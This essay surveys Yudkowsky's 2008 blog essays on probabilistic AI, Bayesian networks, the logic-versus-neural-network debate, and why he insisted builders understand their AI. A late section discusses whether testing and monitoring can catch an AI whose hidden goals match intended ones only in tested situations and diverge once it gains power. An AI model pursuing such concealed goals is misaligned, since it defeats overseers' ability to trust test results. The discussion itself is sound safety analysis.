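# Early rationalist hopes for probabilistic AI and the decline of Bayesian graphical models

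## What did the early rationalist essays hope for, and what is needed to follow them?

Between 2006 and 2009 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote several hundred essays for the blog Overcoming Bias. Most were about human reasoning and how it goes wrong, but a smaller group, mainly from 2008, was about artificial intelligence. In these posts (the 2008 essays, for short) Yudkowsky argued that intelligence follows mathematical laws, chiefly those of probability, and that anyone who wanted to build a thinking machine should understand those laws first. After 2012, however, the field came to rely on neural networks, systems whose makers adjust millions or billions of numbers until the output is good, usually with little idea of what each number contributes. Whether this refuted the essays depends on what Yudkowsky hoped for and on how much probabilistic reasoning goes on inside neural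 networks.

### The author and his purpose

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The title page of his *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) lists him as a research fellow there. He shared Overcoming Bias with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In 2009 his essays moved to a new site, LessWrong, whose readers came to call themselves rationalists, meaning people who study statistics and the psychology of error to think better. This use of the word has little to do with the rationalist philosophers of the seventeenth century.

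On his own website, Yudkowsky listed two subjects, human rationality and AI, which were more closely related than they look. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky's first post on Overcoming Bias in *Minds*, an introduction to one part of the essays' 2015 book edition. In the post, Yudkowsky traces whatever he knew about rationality to his struggle with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can solve problems in any field. A person who wants to reason better already has a working brain, but an AI designer has to make "a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands", and so needs a full account of what good reasoning is.

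Yudkowsky also wanted such an account for safety reasons. He expected that an AI able to redesign itself would improve quickly and far exceed human ability, and he used the term Friendly AI for one whose preferences would still agree with those of people. The posts on probability and AI appeared alongside many others on politics, quantum physics and the foundations of morality. The LessWrong Wiki index labels several of them, including *Beautiful Probability* and *Trust in Bayes*, "lawful intelligence".

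### The hope

Yudkowsky believed that any process that reaches true beliefs must somehow weigh evidence as probability theory prescribes. He hoped that probability theory, together with causal networks (diagrams of what causes what, with probabilities attached), would show what intelligence consists of, much as the theory of lift explains how something without a bird's wings can fly. Researchers with that understanding could then design an AI whose workings they could follow and whose goals they could set, without having to copy the brain or trust a method that worked for reasons nobody knew.

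Yudkowsky had come to this view by stages. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), he wrote that in 2001 he collected techniques and saw the rules of probability as one neat tool among others. The physicist E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* changed his mind, because Jaynes treated those rules as laws that every reasoner must follow. He concluded from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* that one exact theory of uncertain reasoning could have saved him years of work on special cases. He threw out his earlier AI designs and resolved to keep only what he understood well enough to see that no other way would work.

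Yudkowsky used "Bayes-structure" for the part of a mind that weighs evidence in the right way, after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century clergyman whose rule for revising probabilities is explained below. According to a summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Searching for Bayes-Structure*, a later LessWrong post that reopened the February 2008 essay for discussion, a mind that arrives at true beliefs must contain at least one process that is "at least vaguely Bayesian". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted their late-2008 blog debate about how fast AI would improve. In an exchange there about what babies are born with, Yudkowsky explained that by Bayes's rule he meant revising beliefs on evidence that is likelier in one case than in another. A system's procedures can do that without the rule being written anywhere in the program, so a neural network might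 qualify.

The hope for engineering required more, because designers would have to know where this structure lay and put it there deliberately. In a list of his positions from December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights, and that Bayesian networks were the standard example of both. Hanson doubted this. He contrasted architecture with content, the many small pieces of knowledge in a system, and thought that AI programs had far too little content while researchers kept recycling a few architectural ideas. He remarked that some systems may simply be a mass of details that one has to master as details. Yudkowsky expressly presented his list without justifications, so readers had little argument to go on for this point.

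### Logical AI and neural networks

To follow the early essays, a reader needs to know about two approaches to AI. In logical AI, a programmer stores facts as symbolic statements, and the program derives further statements by rules of deduction. Given "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal", it derives "Socrates is mortal", and the same rule works whatever the words stand for. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) described symbols as the basic units of computation in such systems. The best-known large attempt is Cyc, a project begun in 1984 whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Deduction has the advantage of never leading from true premises to a false conclusion. But most everyday knowledge has exceptions, most evidence is partial, and plain deduction has no way to record that a conclusion is merely likely.

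A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the units of the next layer. The network acquires facts through training rather than from people writing them in. The training method, called gradient descent, computes how wrong the output is, finds whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

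To illustrate the procedure with one weight, suppose the network multiplies its input by w, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The squared error is (2w − 6)², which is 16 at w = 1. The slope of the error there is −16, so increasing w reduces the error. Increasing w by 0.05 times the size of the slope takes it to 1.8 and the error down to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3. Real networks do the same with all their weights at once, over many examples. Deep learning is this kind of training applied to networks with many layers.

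By 1990 each approach had its partisans. The MIT researcher Patrick Winston, introducing Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, noted that some people looking for a compact explanation of intelligence expected neural networks soon to overtake symbol manipulation. ("Connectionist" is the older word for the neural-network camp.)

### Probability as a degree of belief

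Jaynes and Yudkowsky treat probabilities as degrees of belief, which measure what someone knows about a case. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes says that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to any physical tendency in the world. Many textbooks instead define a probability as a frequency. For example, a coin has probability one half of landing heads because about half of a long run of tosses land that way. This definition makes it hard to give a probability that one particular patient has cancer, since she either has it or does not.

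Degrees of belief in this sense have to obey rules, which makes them more than strong or weak feelings. Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* compares them to a lump of clay that a person spreads over the possible outcomes. If a lamp can flash red, green or blue, extra clay for blue has to come from red or green, because the total is always 100%. Degrees of belief can also be checked against events. A person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often their statements prove true. Someone who says "90% sure" on many occasions but is right 70% of the time is poorly calibrated.

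Paying people for accurate probabilities is harder than it sounds. Suppose the lamp flashes red six times in ten and each of the other two colours twice, and the player wins whatever she staked on the colour that comes up. Honest stakes of 60, 20 and 20 cents earn an average of 44 cents a round, but staking the whole dollar on red earns 60, so the scheme rewards exaggeration. Yudkowsky asks for a score that is highest on average when the player reports her true probabilities. He also requires that two flashes earn the same total whether they are scored separately or as a single event. If a player gave the first result 60% and then, having seen it, gave the second 25%, she gave the pair 0.60 × 0.25 = 15%. The score must therefore turn multiplied probabilities into added scores, which the logarithm does, so the score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. In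 base 2, a probability of 25% scores −2, and the score falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

### Bayes's rule, worked once

Bayesian inference means revising the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence. Yudkowsky's introduction to the subject, *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), which he also called *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning*, starts with a medical screening problem. Among women aged forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who do not. The reader has to work out how likely it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

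Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these test positive. Of the other 9,900, 9.6%, or about 950, also test positive. So of the about 1,030 women who test positive, 80 have cancer, which is about 7.8%. In the studies that Yudkowsky cites, only around 15% of doctors got this right, and most put the figure between 70% and 80%. They seem to have confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test. When researchers stated the problem in whole numbers of women, as above, 46% of doctors solved it.

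Write H for the hypothesis (cancer), E for the evidence (a positive test), and P(H|E) for the probability of H given E. Then the rule is

P(H|E) = P(E|H) P(H) / [P(E|H) P(H) + P(E|not H) P(not H)]

Substituting the numbers gives 0.80 × 0.01 divided by (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99), again about 7.8%. P(H), the 1%, is the prior probability, and the 7.8% is the posterior. A positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by the ratio of 80% to 9.6%, a little over 8. If a test came out positive for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 1%.

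The rule also requires the reasoner to ask how the evidence came about. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Yudkowsky recalls an old puzzle about a mathematician with two children. If someone asks her whether at least one is a boy and she answers yes, the probability of two boys is 1/3. If she volunteers that at least one is a boy, the probability is 1/2, because a mother of one boy and one girl could just as easily have mentioned the girl. Someone told him that orthodox statistics gave 1/3 in the second case too, since nobody could know how likely she was to mention a boy or a girl. Yudkowsky replied that this answer already assumed a probability of 1 that she would mention a boy if she had one.

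### From one test to a graphical model

With one disease and one test, the calculation takes only a few lines. Real problems have many variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. A complete table for thirty yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries. A graphical model avoids this table by describing the probability distribution with a graph that shows which variables depend directly on which others. In a Bayesian network the links are arrows, and each variable has a small table giving its probability for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. If none of the thirty variables has more than three parents, 240 numbers are enough.

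The screening problem is almost the smallest possible Bayesian network, with one arrow from cancer to test result and three probabilities. Cancer is a latent variable here, which means the doctor doesn't observe it and must infer it. Exact inference computes the probabilities that the model implies, as in the calculation above. Approximate inference estimates them by random sampling or by replacing the true distribution with a simpler one. It is often the only option for large networks.

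Yudkowsky also explained why the arrow runs from the disease to the test. The 80% detection rate depends on how mammography works, so it should stay the same for a different group of patients, although he warned that one has to check this. If 10% of the women screened have cancer, only the prior needs to change, and a positive result then means about a 48% chance of cancer. If the arrows run from causes to effects, the model is a causal network and also predicts the effects of interventions, such as that rigging the machine to always show "positive" would not give anyone cancer.

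### Dates

- **1988:** Pearl publishes *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, the standard early work on Bayesian networks.
- **2000:** Pearl publishes *Causality*, on networks whose arrows stand for causes.
- **2003:** Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* appears, five years after his death. Yudkowsky posts his introduction to Bayes's rule.
- **2006–2009:** Yudkowsky writes for Overcoming Bias. Most of the posts on AI and probability date from 2008.
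- **2012:** In March the Association for Computing Machinery announces that Pearl has won the Turing Award for 2011, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning. That autumn a deep neural network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- **2020–2022:** OpenAI presents GPT-3, a large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and in November 2022 releases ChatGPT to the public.

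## Why did the 2008 essays refuse to choose between logical AI and neural networks?

People who heard that Yudkowsky worked on AI often asked him whether he built neural networks or expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He thought this was a false choice and explained why in three posts published between 13 and 17 November 2008. In his 1998 mailing-list message, he had already called both approaches "flat wrong" and added that programmers would have to build thought by hand. By 2008 he had come to think that rejecting both was worth little without a definite alternative.

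### Rejecting a design is not a design

In *Selling Nonapples* (2008), Yudkowsky compared two ways of programming robots. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had invented the subsumption architecture, in which many small modules react directly to sensor input. The modules run asynchronously, and none of them keeps a map of the world or plans ahead. If an insect-like robot's leg hits an obstacle, for example, a module lifts the leg higher. Brooks believed that intelligence would emerge from many such reflexes interacting with the environment.

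Yudkowsky objected that this mostly describes what the design lacks. A builder whose wooden wagon keeps catching fire has not chosen a new material by announcing that the next one will be made of "nonwood". Similarly, a programmer who hears "asynchronous" learns only that the modules do not run in step. Synchrony had kept the modules from interfering with each other, so a programmer who gives it up needs another way to prevent interference. Yudkowsky thought the programmer of Brooks's robots had to supply the missing order by hand, module by module, until the reflexes combined into sensible behaviour. He connected this with a result from learning theory. A system that assumes more about its environment learns faster where the assumptions hold and more slowly where they fail, so dropping assumptions can also slow learning.

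His contrasting example was CES (C++ for Embedded Systems), a language by Sebastian Thrun, a roboticist who had criticised Brooks's approach. *A Framework for Programming Embedded Systems* (Thrun, 1998) presented two new ideas, computing with uncertain information and programming a robot by teaching it. A CES variable can hold a probability distribution instead of a single number, and the programmer can leave a gap in the code for the system to fill from training examples, using methods such as gradient descent. According to Yudkowsky, Thrun programmed a small mail-delivery robot in 137 lines and trained it in under two hours, and estimated that comparable systems needed at least a hundred times as much code. A 5,000-line program for working out a robot's position shrank to 52 lines.

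These are Thrun's figures for his own language, and they do not quite measure what Yudkowsky wanted to show. He gave no sign that the longer programs used subsumption. The CES programs are short because the language supplies the code for probabilities and optimisation. This is good evidence that a definite structure saves a programmer work, but weak evidence against Brooks. CES also relied on gradient descent, so Yudkowsky's favourite alternative already included the method used to train neural networks.

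Several readers defended Brooks. A commenter named Shane had once asked about subsumption while talking to a roboticist at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, who had led a German team that won the robot football world cup. The roboticist said that all the top teams he knew of used subsumption because it worked very well and was the simplest way to program many things. Yudkowsky, who had called it "nearly impossible to program", replied that he would now treat his information as unstable until he learned more. He had already conceded that the Roomba vacuum cleaner, from Brooks's company iRobot, apparently used subsumption and had surely made more money than Thrun's prize-winning car. Another commenter, Venu, argued that people had built working robots this way, so a real architecture must exist. Yudkowsky came close to agreeing. After Hanson remarked that critics of economics often just demand "non-equilibrium"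 or "non-selfish" models, Yudkowsky wrote that such people deserved much stronger criticism than Brooks, who had at least written real programs.

### What the car Stanley used

An earlier survey, *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics* (Thrun, 2000), conjectured that a robot that represents its own uncertainty and acts on it will do better than one that does not. The best-known test came in October 2005, when Thrun's team at Stanford won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless cars organised by the US military's research agency. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) reports that 195 teams registered, 23 raced and five finished. Stanford's car, Stanley, took just under seven hours. In the first race, in March 2004, no vehicle had covered more than 5% of the course.

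Yudkowsky recalled Thrun saying that the key was a common representation of uncertainty for many different sensors, and he guessed that this meant Bayesian methods. The team's paper bears him out. Stanley's software estimated 15 quantities, including the car's position, orientation and velocity, a hundred times a second. It did so with a version of the Kalman filter, which applies Bayesian inference to a stream of noisy measurements. To see the idea, suppose that satellite positioning puts the car 10 metres along a road, with an error variance of 4, and the wheel sensors put it at 12 metres, with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent and follow the bell curve, the best estimate weights each reading by the inverse of its variance:

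(10/4 + 12/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 11.6 metres

The new variance is 1/(1/4 + 1/1) = 0.8, lower than either sensor's alone. More sensors can be added to the same sum as long as their readings come with a measure of their error.

Stanley also built maps from laser, camera and radar data and had a module that planned its path. Brooks's approach excluded both maps and planning. But in other respects the car was closer to Brooks's approach than Yudkowsky's post suggests. About thirty modules ran in parallel, each at its own pace, with no master process and no synchronisation between them. The software time-stamped all data and used the stamps to combine readings from different sources. The engineers had therefore replaced synchrony with a specific alternative, as Yudkowsky recommended, and the result shows that asynchrony itself had not made Brooks's robots hard to program.

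One commenter asked whether Stanley ran on CES, noting that the team's paper did not mention the language. Venu pointed out that Thrun's team had relied heavily on supervised learning, or training on examples labelled with the right answers, which Yudkowsky had criticised as a way of giving an AI its goals. Thrun and colleagues list both machine learning and probabilistic reasoning among the car's main technologies. According to Wikipedia's *Stanley (vehicle)*, logs of human driving made Stanley better at detecting shadows, which had caused many of the failures in 2004. Yudkowsky could accept supervised learning for this purpose and still reject it for teaching an AI what to value, which is a much larger matter. But the car's success depended on learning from examples as well as on Bayesian estimation, so it cannot count as a victory for probability alone.

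### How little of the work deduction does

The next post, *The Nature of Logic*, discussed the failure of logical AI, which many people took to show that reason or mathematics could not produce intelligence. Yudkowsky answered by turning the syllogism about Socrates into a story. Someone sees Socrates about to drink hemlock and tells a logical database that Socrates is human. The program prints that Socrates is mortal, and the person knocks the cup away.

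In the Socrates example, almost all the thinking happens outside the computer. A person has to pick out Socrates as a stable object and notice that he resembles other objects that talk and wear clothes. Someone also had to decide that "human" was a category worth having and learn what hemlock does to humans. Afterwards, the person has to connect the printed line with the man in the room, want him to live, and find a way to save him. The program only checks that the conclusion follows. The rules of logic determine which conclusions are permissible, but not which one is worth drawing while Socrates is holding the hemlock. Yudkowsky concluded that the failure of such programs to become intelligent revealed little about mathematical theories of thought, because the programs applied mathematics to so little of the thinking.

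He thought deduction was excellent for some purposes, such as proving that a computer chip multiplies correctly. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far too many to test. An engineer can instead describe the transistors in logical statements and derive a general statement about multiplication. Each step preserves truth, so a million steps are as safe as one. But this works only because a transistor is almost always exactly on or exactly off. Everyday statements about people have more exceptions. If each step relies on a new premise that is true 999 times in 1,000, and the errors are independent, the chance that every premise is true is 99% after ten steps, about 37% after a thousand, and practically zero after a million.

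Everyday reasoners also have to take conclusions back. AI researchers had tried to handle this with nonmonotonic logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Yudkowsky considered these messy and thought that Bayesian networks handled such cases far better, for example when an earthquake may have set off a burglar alarm. One reader objected that he was making the logical camp look narrower than it was, since by the 1970s its members already knew that ordinary deduction was not enough and were exploring many kinds of logic. This correction to the history is fair, but it doesn't affect the point about Socrates, because a system with a better logic would still have needed someone to type in the facts.

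### The Lemon Glazing Fallacy

In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, Yudkowsky turned to the way people had argued for neural networks. As he told it, they reasoned that logical systems had failed to produce real AI, that intelligence was therefore not logical, and that the field needed neural networks instead. He named this the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, because the same pattern can recommend any ingredient at all:

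1. All earlier attempts at AI failed to produce real intelligence.
2. All earlier attempts lacked lemon glazing.
3. Therefore an AI with lemon glazing will succeed.

Both premises may well be true, but they describe only systems without the glazing, so they don't show what a system with it would do. The argument is more persuasive when people believe that there are only two options. Suppose that exactly one of 10,000 techniques will work and that all are equally likely. If one fails, the probability of each of the others rises from 1/10,000 to 1/9,999. If people think that only two techniques exist, the same failure raises the probability of the other from 1/2 to 1. Nearly all the argument's force comes from the assumption that nothing else is possible. Yudkowsky accused the promoters of neural networks of creating that impression by dividing the field so that every failure of any other kind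 of program seemed to count in their favour.

A system's failure also does not show which part was at fault. A computer stops working when someone pulls out its power cord, but that does not mean a good computer has no processor. Yudkowsky applied this rule to his own opinions. He believed that the old logical systems would never become generally intelligent, even on a computer the size of the moon, but he based this on his theory of intelligence and denied that their past failures were even suggestive evidence. This goes further than Bayes's rule allows. If logical AI had a real chance of working, a thousand failures should lower one's confidence in it. The failures would be uninformative only if every method, good or bad, was bound to fail at that stage, for instance because computers were still too slow.

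A commenter joked that Bayesian networks might be the new lemon glazing. The charge is unfair, since Yudkowsky pointed to what the networks could do and did not recommend them on the grounds that logic and neural networks had failed. He used them as the first of several examples of systems that belonged to neither camp.

### Systems that fit neither camp

Promoters of neural networks liked to describe them as parallel, decentralised and able to learn. Bayesian networks have these properties too, and they can reason from incomplete evidence. As with a logical system, a programmer can also prove their rules, deriving them from the axioms of probability. Yudkowsky insisted that Bayesian networks were a distinct kind of algorithm with their own properties, rather than a mixture of logic and neural networks.

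He had seen another example at a neuroscience seminar, where a legged robot learned to go from walking to running in about a minute while a support kept it from falling over. A network of around twenty artificial neurons controlled it. The builders had studied real nervous systems closely and given every neuron its own name and equation. This was literally a neural network, and more faithful to biology than most, but its builders understood every part of it. It had very little in common with the large trained networks that usually went by the name.

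The remaining example was Google's translation program. Someone at a conference told Yudkowsky that it was a triumph for the anti-logical side, because nobody on the team spoke Arabic and yet they had built an Arabic translator from a huge collection of texts. Yudkowsky thought this no more remarkable than the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue being poor chess players. He believed that the program used well-understood Bayesian methods. In its textbook form, such a program looks for the English sentence e that maximizes P(a|e) × P(e), where a is the Arabic sentence. P(e) is the probability that someone would write e, and P(a|e) is the probability that a would be its Arabic translation. Both can be estimated from existing texts.

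Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, was at the same conference, so Yudkowsky asked him. Norvig answered that the team had started with an actual Bayesian calculation and then moved a couple of steps away from it. Yudkowsky said it had probably never been the real calculation, because such programs treat words as independent when they are not. Norvig replied that they had settled what kind of algorithm it was, and "now we're just haggling over the price." The exchange supports Yudkowsky's claim that the translator was neither logical AI nor a neural network. It also shows that engineers departed from the exact rule when doing so gave better translations. In 2016 Google began to replace the whole method with a neural network.

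### Respect for the method and scorn for the marketing

Yudkowsky had a mixed opinion of neural networks. He explained their history through the perceptron, a simple network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT pointed out in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that a perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To do so, a perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t would have to output 0 for (0, 0), so t must be at least 0. It would also have to output 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than t. Since t is at least 0, the sum of the weights is then greater than t as well, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 for (1, 1).

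Extra layers do not help if every unit only multiplies and adds, because doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. Layers of nonlinear units can help, but for years hardly anyone knew how to train them. The solution was backpropagation, which finds the slope of the error for every weight by working backwards from the output. For example, suppose a network has one unit in each layer and, for simplicity, no nonlinear function. The input is 1, the first weight is 1, the second is 2, and the right answer is 6. The output is 2, so the squared error is 16 and its slope with respect to the output is −8. Multiplying −8 by the hidden unit's value, 1, gives a slope of −8 for the second weight. Multiplying −8 by the second weight, 2, gives a slope of −16 for the hidden unit, and multiplying that by the input, 1, gives −16 for the first weight. Gradient descent can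 then use these slopes to adjust both weights.

Yudkowsky called this method clever and, more importantly, useful on a wide range of real problems. He thought it involved much deeper mathematics than the syllogism about Socrates, and compared the difference to that between Newton and Aristotle. He even considered a neural network easier to analyse than a logical database, since more of the real work happens inside the computer. But he was annoyed that promoters of neural networks, in his words, "left out the math" and presented them as a rebellion of freedom against order. He also complained that people still presented them as revolutionary after thirty years without real AI, though he added that this record did not prove anything in particular.

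A commenter using the name Marvin Minsky soon disputed the post's history, accusing Yudkowsky of repeating misinformation from people who had not read *Perceptrons*. The commenter said that even a network with many layers could not tell whether a picture contained one connected object or several, unless it had roughly as many layers as the picture had points. The username alone does not prove that Minsky wrote the comment, but he made the same complaint in a recorded interview for the website Web of Stories. He said that because of a "false rumor" that neural networks had overcome the limits in the book, nobody had made progress on the limits of networks with many layers but no loops.

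The claim about layers is too strong. A network without loops can trace connections in stages, doubling the distance each time, so a picture with a million points needs about twenty stages. But the network would need an enormous number of units, and training would not necessarily find the solution. Yudkowsky replied that he had never called the book invalid, and that he was not surprised if no one had trained a network to do this task. He added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." Readers later argued about how much this remark predicted, but it at least shows that his doubts went beyond the marketing.

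His account of the book's influence is also doubtful. Yudkowsky (2001) wrote on another mailing list that the proof had "killed off" the entire field, and in 2008 that it had stopped research for ten years. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website Daily Papert, Papert says that people read the book as the death of neural networks although it had shown much less, and admits that it was misleading to suggest that one-layer networks were the heart of the subject. According to the essayist gwern's summary, Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that the neural-network researchers already knew the main result from drafts, which had circulated for about four years, and that most of them thought it unimportant. If so, the proof alone can hardly have ended their work.

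### Was the divide real?

One commenter on *Logical or Connectionist AI?* accepted Yudkowsky's technical points but defended the dichotomy as a description of two cultures. For many people in the 1980s, the commenter wrote, "neural networks" stood for continuous mathematics in general, as opposed to the discrete steps of logic. AI researchers at the time did not learn continuous mathematics and did not want it in their papers, which may help explain why backpropagation took so long to arrive. On this view, the two camps were broad and distinct, though a few researchers had made connections between them.

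This reply is stronger than it looks because it accounts for all of Yudkowsky's exceptions. Bayesian networks, the running robot, the translator and CES all compute with continuous quantities, as neural networks do. Yudkowsky was right that the failure of logic did not establish the case for backpropagation in particular. But a researcher who moved from logic to continuous methods in the 1980s, without knowing which of them would succeed, was making a reasonable bet. Another commenter gave a practical reason for the marketing: AI researchers had promised too much and lost their funding more than once, so they could get money only by distancing themselves from earlier attempts.

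Minsky had rejected the same dichotomy in his 1990 essay, but drew a very different lesson. He thought the logical camp cared too much about consistency and proof, which left its programs unable to use analogies or near misses. He also criticized the neural-network camp for wanting as little built-in structure as possible. He pointed out that even an architecture that seems neutral contains assumptions about which things are similar, much as Yudkowsky later argued that no system can learn without assumptions. Minsky proposed combining many kinds of representation. He suggested that when someone hears "Mary gave Jack the book", the brain produces a picture of the scene, a sense of the movements, a script for giving, and guesses about both people's motives. If one of these fails, the mind can switch to another.

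Yudkowsky made fun of people who tried to escape the choice between logical AI and neural networks by proposing a hybrid of the two. Minsky wanted more than a hybrid, calling for many representations and machinery to manage them, but he and Yudkowsky still disagreed about what a theory of intelligence could look like. Minsky thought both camps were imitating physics, with its few simple laws, when they should have looked to biology. He saw the brain as thousands of specialised systems that evolution had put together, and he did not expect a few mathematical operations to describe it. Yudkowsky's idea of Bayes-structure allowed a brain to have thousands of different parts, but he could not accept Minsky's advice to stop looking for a unified theory.

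Minsky's forecast about neural networks was wrong. He thought uniform networks lacked the short-term memory and internal organisation to parse sentences or reason towards a goal. Today's large language models do both, although they consist mostly of one kind of layer repeated many times.

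## Why did the essays insist that builders understand how an AI works?

Large language models work, though their makers cannot explain most of what happens inside them. Yudkowsky objected to building AI this way long before anyone had succeeded at it. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, posted on 7 December 2008, he recalled a conversation with a man who thought neural networks were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky answered that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it rather than about the network, so it cannot be why the network works well.

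### The argument

The man then said that intelligence was too difficult to understand, so people needed a way to build AI without understanding it. Yudkowsky replied that even if they managed this, they could not predict a good outcome, and for all they knew the AI would kill orphans. The man next suggested copying the brain neuron by neuron, but this would leave them just as ignorant.

Yudkowsky had heard several plans of this kind:

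- Buy a supercomputer that performs as many operations per second as the brain, and run the most advanced neural networks on it.
- Wait until the Internet is complex enough for intelligence to emerge from it.
- Type a huge number of common-sense facts into a computer.
- Scan a human brain in detail and duplicate its parts.
- Simulate evolution with an enormous amount of computing power.

He thought all of them were ways for people to convince themselves that they could build an AI without knowing how intelligence works. He still expected that duplicating the brain or simulating evolution would eventually succeed, although simulating evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. He did not say the same about running neural networks on a supercomputer, the plan closest to what AI companies later did.

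Yudkowsky's main complaint was that such plans encourage bad habits. People who do not understand intelligence start to feel that nobody could. He called this the mind projection fallacy, Jaynes's term for mistaking the state of one's own knowledge for a property of the world. Not understanding intelligence also made people poor critics of each other. The promoters of neural networks listed the faults of logical AI for years, but they never asked its supporters to explain, step by step, how deductions would produce intelligence, and they could not have answered the same question about their own networks.

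Yudkowsky compared the field of AI to alchemy. Alchemists memorised what they could do with acids and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was hard to make, but they didn't suspect that they lacked a theory of atoms and molecules. Once chemists had that theory, the work became easier and they could tell which goals were impossible. Yudkowsky concluded that hopes are usually unjustified when people lack the insight that would justify them.

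Alchemy is a favourable example for the essays' argument because chemistry turned out to have a compact theory, but farmers bred better crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Hanson replied that anyone relying on future insights should ask how often they occur and how many AI development would need, and he did not find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time.

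### Success and safety

The essay argues that people who do not understand intelligence have no good reason to expect their AI project to work. It also argues that if the project does work, they have no good reason to expect the AI to do what they want. The second claim can be true even if the first is false.

Hanson replied to the claim about safety in the same week, arguing that builders can test what they do not understand. He asked why people could not monitor AIs as they passed through near-human levels of ability, slowing development where necessary. In a post on the day *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* appeared, he read Yudkowsky as holding that an AI's values while it is weak reveal little about its values once it is strong. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a theoretically clean design whose values would be predictable, almost to the point of proof, at any level of ability.

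An AI that behaves well in every test may have the goals its builders intended, or it may have different goals that lead to the same actions in every situation tested so far but would lead to others if it had more power. The test results are the same in both cases, so to tell which is true, the builders would have to look at how the AI chooses its actions. How well tests predict later behavior depends largely on how much later situations differ from the tested ones. If an AI's abilities grow slowly, each round of tests is a fair guide to the next stage, and Hanson's proposal looks reasonable, but Yudkowsky expected the growth to be sudden.

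### Why this favoured Bayesian networks

Yudkowsky told Hanson that an AI would learn most of its knowledge as it ran, but that its first version could hardly do without Bayes's rule and causal graphs. When people design a Bayesian network, they name every variable, and an expert can check the probabilities in every table against experience.

In the chapter *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014), Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom ranked methods by how easily people can inspect them. They imagined a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The program receives no information about race, yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. If the program is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. They considered decision trees, which reach a verdict through a series of simple questions,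 and Bayesian networks "much more transparent to programmer inspection". With either method, an auditor might discover that the program was using addresses, which can stand in for race.

The example supports the ranking less well than it seems to. An auditor who suspects that the address affects the recommendation can give any program, including a neural network, the same application twice with only the address changed, and compare the results. Reading the tables is an advantage when the auditor does not know what to suspect, or when the program has combined several facts into something that does not appear on the application form.

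MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), written by its director Luke Muehlhauser, quoted the passage from a draft of the chapter. Muehlhauser presented it as part of a common view that many of the most powerful AI methods are also among the least transparent. Logical systems are usually easier to inspect than statistical ones, and for some of them engineers can prove that the program meets its specification. If this view is right, people concerned about safety should invest more in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones clearer. MIRI later looked for alternatives to gradient descent. But Muehlhauser had doubts about ranking methods by transparency in this way. In a footnote, he pointed out that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no familiar concepts may be no more transparent than a large neural network. He also asked whether a comparison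 between 200 logical rules and 200 nodes would give the same result with 100,000 of each, and how much of a system's transparency comes from a good user interface.

### Does the ranking hold?

In a network of ten yes-or-no variables, none with more than three parents, the tables hold at most 80 numbers, and a doctor or an engineer could check them in an afternoon. With 10,000 variables, there may be 80,000 numbers. People can still look up any one of them and query the network for the probability of any variable given the evidence, but nobody can keep the whole network in mind.

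The variables' names are a greater problem than the size. A program that learns latent variables from data selects ones that help predict the data, and these need not correspond to anything people have a word for. The data also don't determine the names. If two latent variables have the same range of values, the programmer can swap their labels throughout the model without changing any predictions.

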